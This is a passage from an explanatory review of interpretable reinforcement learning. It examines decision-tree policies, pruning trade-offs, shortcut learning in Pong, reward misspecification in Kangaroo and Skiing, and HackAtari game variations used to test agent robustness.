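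In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the small tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and the results lead to action 7. The agent chose action 7 in 99.7 percent of the recorded situations that reach this point, so the tree is very accurate there. But a reader can't tell from the tree whether the agent was chasing a dot or avoiding a ghost. When Qian and colleagues had a language model describe the decision, it could only repeat that one feature was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

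Such a tree still shows that once the network has computed its 16 features, a series of simple comparisons can reproduce the agent's choice. It also shows which features to investigate. Researchers could move a ghost in the emulator, see which features change, and perhaps work out what feature 13 responds to. Until they do, people can read the action selector without knowing what its concepts mean. The Lunar Lander trees are much easier to understand because a condition such as "vertical speed is at most −0.05" has an obvious physical meaning. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using vision-language models to name the Atari features.

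The user study doesn't settle whether people understand the trees. Fifty participants each answered four questions about Ms. Pac-Man by following a tree to an action. The researchers recorded the answers and response times and asked participants how much they trusted the tree. The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But they tested only one tree, didn't compare it with an alternative, and asked questions that participants could answer just by comparing numbers with thresholds.

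The participants also seem to have worked with an older tree. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. These values fit a tree that Qian and Zhao (2025) published in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, not the one in *ReShap*. One question, for example, gives 6,892.5 for feature 12, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,187.5 for feature 2, and three comparisons in the older tree lead from these values to action 7. The older method fitted its Ms. Pac-Man trees to only 36 situations, chosen to lie on the borders between actions, whereas ReShap uses every recorded situation. If the participants did use the older tree, their answers are not evidence about ReShap's tree.

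People who can predict the tree's actions perfectly may still mispredict the agent's. Suppose people predict the tree's action correctly 90 percent of the time, and the tree agrees with the agent 78 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, people would predict the tree correctly and the tree would match the agent in only about 70 percent of cases.

### How much return a smaller tree loses

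Pruning a large tree makes it easier to read, but at some point it begins to play worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, traced this for ten control tasks, none of them Atari games. They copied neural networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then cut the trees down step by step. Their most successful method works like this:

1. Run the tree and count how often each node comes into use.
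2. Remove a batch of the least-used nodes, and merge branches that now lead to the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree. If its return is high enough, keep it. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

The return required at step $i$ is

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big),$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the previous tree's return, $\Delta$ is the largest drop allowed in one step, $\Phi$ is the lowest return allowed at all, and $\Gamma$ is the original tree's return minus $\Delta$. Suppose the original tree earned 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 100. If the previous tree earned 180, the next must earn at least 170.

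The check is necessary because a rarely used node can be vital. In the invented episode, only 4 percent of decisions were critical, so a node that handled only those could be among the first removed.

The table shows some of the trees for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine control. The original network achieved a return of 262, and 200 counts as solving the task.

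| Leaves | Return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ±95.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 | ±110.2 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ±149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ±164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ±91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ±157.2 |

The return falls as the tree shrinks from 1,024 leaves to 116, but the tree with 32 leaves does better than the one with 126. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that had fitted the training data too closely. Chance may also contribute, since the spreads are very wide and two trees that differ by only one leaf have returns of 206.4 and 168.2. Picking the best of many pruned trees also favours those that scored well by luck. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by running each selected policy for another 100 episodes and reporting only those results.

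Agreement with the original network would probably change more smoothly than return during pruning. If pruning replaces a branch with its most common action, agreement on the tree's training data can only fall or stay the same. A smaller tree may therefore recover its return while its decisions move further from the network's. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method checks only the return, so it would accept such a tree.

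Results also varied by task. In CartPole, the researchers cut a tree from eight leaves to six without any loss. In the walking task Walker2d, even the unpruned tree scored only 1,815, against 3,917 for the network. The researchers measured clarity only by the number of leaves, and they note that a larger tree with understandable conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

### Does clarity cost performance?

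In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation is wrong wherever it differs from the model, and that an explanation that never differs would make the original model unnecessary. She also argued that when the inputs are meaningful, a careful search often finds a readable model that is just as accurate.

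Some results from reinforcement learning support her. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, who proved that a small oblique tree can solve any maze of a certain kind. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, simplifying a policy up to a point did not hurt performance in Lunar Lander, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. They suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. But they criticise the maze paper for assuming that any tree is readable, since each condition in an oblique tree can be a formula.

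The evidence from harder games is less favourable. None of Kohler and colleagues' simple policies solved Seaquest, so we can't assume that a readable policy will be available when an agent needs one. One might still exist for Seaquest, because they tried only small policies made by copying, and policies with better concepts might do better.

Whether clarity reduces performance in Atari also depends on where the meaningful inputs come from. Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where inputs such as age and previous convictions already have names, whereas an Atari agent starts with pixels. In Boxing, Grandien and colleagues' rules kept up with the deep agent only when their objects came from the console's memory. Much of the performance lost to clarity in that game therefore came from the difficulty of producing a reliable list of objects.

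Explaining an opaque agent may also be worthwhile even if a readable one would play as well. Gyevnar and Towers note that engineers routinely investigate faults after a system has gone into use. Such an investigation has to establish why that system failed. If a deep agent misses an easy ball in Pong, a readable agent that returns it may be a good replacement, but its rules don't show why the deep agent missed.

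## Finding and correcting decisions made for the wrong reasons

An agent can play well by learning a shortcut, which means that it bases a decision on a feature that correlates with the relevant one only in the game it trained on. The return doesn't reveal the shortcut as long as the correlation lasts, and a faithful copy of the agent has the same fault. A readable policy can reveal it, because a person can see which concepts its conditions use. Researchers found a shortcut in Pong this way, then altered the game to check whether deep agents had it too.

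### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues, who describe the fault as previously unknown, found it by following the decisions of an unguided SCoBot. Its tree compared the heights of the player's and opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every tenth frame, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6 percent between them.

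The invented Pong frame from the first section shows why the shortcut works. The player's paddle is at y = 95, and a rule moves it up or down if its target is more than 4 pixels away.

| Version of the game | Ball | Opponent | Rule that follows the ball | Rule that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 81 | UP | UP |
| Opponent stands still | 80 | 130 | UP | DOWN |

In the original game, both rules choose the same action nearly all the time, so they earn about the same return. They choose different actions only when something breaks the link between the opponent and the ball.

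Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent followed the opponent instead of the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This is plausible for a deep agent but less so for SCoBots, which got their list of objects from the console's memory. A flickering ball normally stays on that list. The opponent's and the ball's positions are so highly correlated that the agent may have learned to follow one rather than the other by chance. The ball alone is enough to play well, since VIPER's Pong tree scored 21 without receiving the opponent's position.

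Importance maps, a type of saliency map, had not revealed the problem. For deep PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were aiming the ball past their opponent.

### Hiding and freezing the opponent

The researchers tested their suspicion with two altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent's paddle is invisible but keeps playing. In LazyEnemy, the paddle is visible but, after returning the ball, stands still until the player hits the ball back.

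In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain how such changes work. The games' source code is not public, so their software overwrites bytes in the console's memory during play. Pong stores the opponent's vertical position in two bytes, 21 and 50. Changing byte 50 has no effect because the game restores it at the next step, so the software changes byte 21. The software compares the ball's last two positions to find the ball's direction. If the ball is moving towards the player, it then puts the opponent back where the opponent was when it hit the ball.

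In NoEnemy, both the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. HackAtari reports that deep agents trained with PPO averaged 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 in LazyEnemy. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is not too hard to learn.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agents. The new agents scored about as well as the unguided ones in the original game, winning points with steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching. They could also play NoEnemy by design, since hiding the opponent does not change the input to a policy that never receives it.

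The researchers also tried a bonus for keeping the paddle level with the ball. A beginner rarely earns the original reward. A steep shot requires hitting the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of the paddle, or 6 pixels out of a range of 156, and the opponent returns about 22 percent of these shots. The chance of winning a point from any one ball is about 6/156 × 0.78, or 3 percent. A random agent took 2,230 steps on average to get its first reward. With the bonus, a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. The researchers report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either, but give no scores.

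### What the Pong tests establish

The researchers trained the deep agents separately, so the SCoBot's tree only suggested what to test in them. NoEnemy tests the deep agent itself, but the result is hard to interpret. A network that has always received images with two paddles may respond erratically to an image with one, even if it normally steers by the ball.

LazyEnemy avoids most of this problem. Both paddles and the ball look the same, and only the opponent's movement changes, when the player has to get into position. The large drop is therefore good evidence that the deep agents depended on the opponent's movement.

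This result doesn't prove that the deep agents ignored the ball. In ordinary Pong the opponent is rarely far from the ball's height, so a network that uses both objects could also make mistakes when it is. The deep agents still did much better in LazyEnemy than random play, which scores −20.1. A more direct test would be to freeze the game at one frame, move only the opponent and see whether the agent's action changes, then do the same with only the ball.

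Deep agents do not all have this fault to the same degree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports LazyEnemy results for agents trained with six algorithms. Five of the six agents' scores fell to between −13 and −18. The sixth agent, trained with IMPALA, only dropped from 9 to 6, and the error margins of those scores overlap. It was weaker than most of the others in the original game, but it evidently relied much less on the opponent. Each agent therefore has to be tested individually for the shortcut.

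### Kangaroo: a reward for the wrong thing

An agent can also do the wrong thing because the reward encourages it. According to the Kangaroo manual, the mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. But she also gets points for punching monkeys. In the HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys led to scores 4.5 times as high as pursuing the goal in the manual. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. They have correctly learned what earns points, so this is not a shortcut in the same sense as in Pong.

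For the guided SCoBots, the researchers added a reward at every step:

$$r = d\,\Delta x - \tfrac{1}{5}\Delta y.$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the player's horizontal and vertical movement in pixels. The route to the joey runs right on the bottom floor and switches direction on each floor above, so $d$ is 1 on floors where the player should go right and −1 on the others. Moving 5 pixels to the right on the bottom floor earns a reward of 5. Climbing 5 pixels earns 1, which is positive because $y$ gets smaller towards the top of the screen.

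With this reward, the guided agents completed the level. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did not, even where their scores were fairly high. The reward almost fully specifies the route, so the result shows that the agents can follow a plan but not that they worked out the goal themselves.

### Skiing: a reward that comes too late

In Skiing, the player has to ski downhill through gates marked by pairs of flags. The game deducts points at every step for the time taken but counts the gates only at the end of the run, so it is hard for an agent to learn which moves earned the final reward.

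The researchers first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags. The agents learned to stop between the flags and stay there. A second term, equal to the skier's downhill speed, made stopping unattractive. The main text of Delfosse and colleagues gives the combined reward as

$$R = \sum_{o}\big(D_o^{\,t} - D_o^{\,t-1}\big) + v_y,$$

where $o$ runs over the two flags, $D_o^{\,t}$ is the skier's distance to flag $o$ at step $t$, and $v_y$ is the downhill speed. The appendix uses the distances themselves instead of their changes. The difference matters, because a reward for being in a good position keeps paying a skier who stands still, while a reward for getting closer does not. With ordinary distances, both formulas as printed would reward moving away from the flags, so the program presumably reverses the sign or uses distances that can be negative.

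With the added rewards, the guided SCoBots averaged −6,530. The paper describes this as reaching human scores, but the human reference is −4,336, and the guided agents' results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3,326.

### Whether the repairs needed a readable policy

The deep agents apparently learned without the added rewards, so their lower scores don't show that the repairs needed a readable policy. Computing such a reward requires the objects' positions, but an ordinary network can learn from it.

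Delfosse and colleagues support this in the HackAtari paper, where they report reproducing the earlier results with the same added rewards. They give no figures, but all the agents in their experiments take pixels as input, which suggests that the rewards help deep agents too. They do show results for a similar case in Seaquest, where the game's own reward favours shooting enemies over rescuing divers. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote a reward function for rescuing divers, and deep agents trained with PPO learned to earn that reward.

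Changing the game can also work. Deep agents learned to reach the joey without any added reward in a version of Kangaroo that had no monkeys or coconuts and started the player on a random floor.

These two faults could also have been found without a readable policy. A video of Kangaroo shows that the agent never climbs, and in Skiing the deep agents scored worse than random play. But in Pong, a video of the original game shows the agent hitting the ball back as it should, and only the tree gave researchers a reason to look at the opponent.

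### Simplified versions of other games

HackAtari applies the same kind of memory editing to many games. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road, and ten bytes hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero turns every car black. The first version had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 HackAtari had more than 224 of 33 games.

The researchers tested for shortcuts mainly with changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, because anyone might do worse at a harder game. In the 2024 experiments, they compared at least three people per game with deep agents trained on 10 million frames. The people practised the original game until they felt comfortable, played it for 5 minutes and then played the variation.

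| Game and change | Agent, original | Agent, changed | Agent trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, other maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
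| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The third column of scores, for agents trained on the changed version, helps explain the drops. In the first four rows, these agents did about as well as the original agents or better, so a good score was still reachable. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even these agents scored 0. Without enemies or barrels, the only remaining rewards are far away, and the agents never found them. A score of 0 in these two games shows only that the agent had not learned to reach the goal, not that it used a misleading feature. The human score in Donkey Kong is the limit at which the researchers stopped the game.

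### The larger study of 2025

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends the tests to 17 games and 32 variations. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. To compare games with different scales, the researchers computed the change in performance as

$$PC = \frac{(M_{mod}-R_{mod})-(M_{orig}-R_{orig})}{|M_{orig}-R_{orig}|},$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, in the modified and the original game. For the 2024 Pong agents, with random scores of −20.1 in LazyEnemy and −20.7 in the original, this gives (7.5 − 36.7) / 36.7, or about −80 percent.

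The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the middle half of the test episodes. The first number is for the original game and the second for the variation.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player in red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Boxing, swapped positions | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
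| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

On average across all games, every type of agent did worse on the variations, but the drops have different causes. Recolouring the boxer changes its brightness in the grey images the network receives, so the agent may fail to recognise its own figure. In Kangaroo, the change removes the points the agent used to collect, as a change to Seaquest did for the deep agents in the NEXUS experiments.

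The effects can be erratic, as in Freeway, where two changes that make crossing the road easier had mixed results. When all cars stood still, the PPO agents' score fell from 31 to about 8, but it rose to 39 in a version that stops the cars at the edge. The IMPALA agents scored 33 in the original game, 35 with all cars standing still, and 11 with the cars stopped at the edge. The paper concludes that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but these results could also mean that networks respond unpredictably to any unfamiliar image.

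Only IMPALA agents stayed above the expert human reference on average in the variations. The paper offers the network's design as an explanation in one place and the training method in another. IMPALA agents differed from most of the others in both, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### How people compared

For the human tests mentioned earlier, the researchers recruited more than 120 people online, with an average age of 33, and had each person practise for 10 to 15 minutes first. People scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it uses a different maze. Even the IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games.

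The gap between people and agents is large, but the study design exaggerates it. The researchers picked variations on which most agents did badly and people could be expected to cope, so we can't tell from these 15 games how often a simplification makes an agent fail. People always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning while they played it, which the agents could not. People also know from everyday life that a parked car is harmless, whereas a Freeway agent has only encountered moving cars.

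### How object-centric agents fared

Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels handled changes in appearance better. In Boxing, agents given binary masks, which fill every object's box with white, scored 96 both in the original game and with the player in red. But swapping the boxers' positions lowered their score to −65, while pixel-based PPO agents scored 57. A list or mask of objects removes irrelevant colours, but the policy can still depend on where objects usually are.

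When the games were changed, SCoBots with decision trees had the smallest overall drop in score, about 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses for object-centric agents. The 20 percent drop is relative to SCoBots' own scores in the original games, so it doesn't mean they played the variations best. It also doesn't show that readability made them robust, because they differ from the deep agents in their input, their concepts and possibly the guidance they received.

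### A procedure for checking a decision

A reader can apply the same approach to other agents. In one frame of Skiing, for example, a SCoBot's decision tree selected RIGHT because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

1. **Read the decision.** Note which concepts led to the action, and ask whether a good player would use them. The distance to a flag is a sensible reason to steer. For a deep agent, a readable policy can only suggest what to look for.
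2. **Form a prediction.** Find a situation in which two explanations lead to different actions. A deep agent that seems to steer by the flags might really steer by a tree that always stands next to them. If someone moves the flags and leaves the tree in place, only an agent that uses the flags should change course.
3. **Alter the game.** Change one thing and keep the objects looking as they normally do. As a control, make a change of the same size that should not matter, such as moving a distant tree. To check that the altered game is still playable, train a new agent on it or ask people to try it.
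4. **Compare.** Look at the actions in matching frames first, then at the returns over whole episodes. A lower return on its own may only mean that the change removed a source of points.
5. **Edit.** Delete the misleading concept, change the condition or correct the reward, depending on where the fault lies. Deleting a concept usually means training the policy again.
6. **Retest.** Run the new policy on the original game, on the altered game and on a further variation that played no part in choosing the edit. The 2025 study warns that researchers may otherwise end up with agents that fit HackAtari's particular changes.

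The rules of a readable policy already show how changing a concept affects the action, so changing the game mainly tests whether the detector and the concepts work as their names suggest. GRAIL's misplaced "left of the ladder" is an example of a concept that doesn't match its name. With a deep agent, behavior in the altered game is the main evidence of what its actions depend on. The network also has no single condition that a person could delete, so correcting it means changing its input, its reward or the games it trains on.
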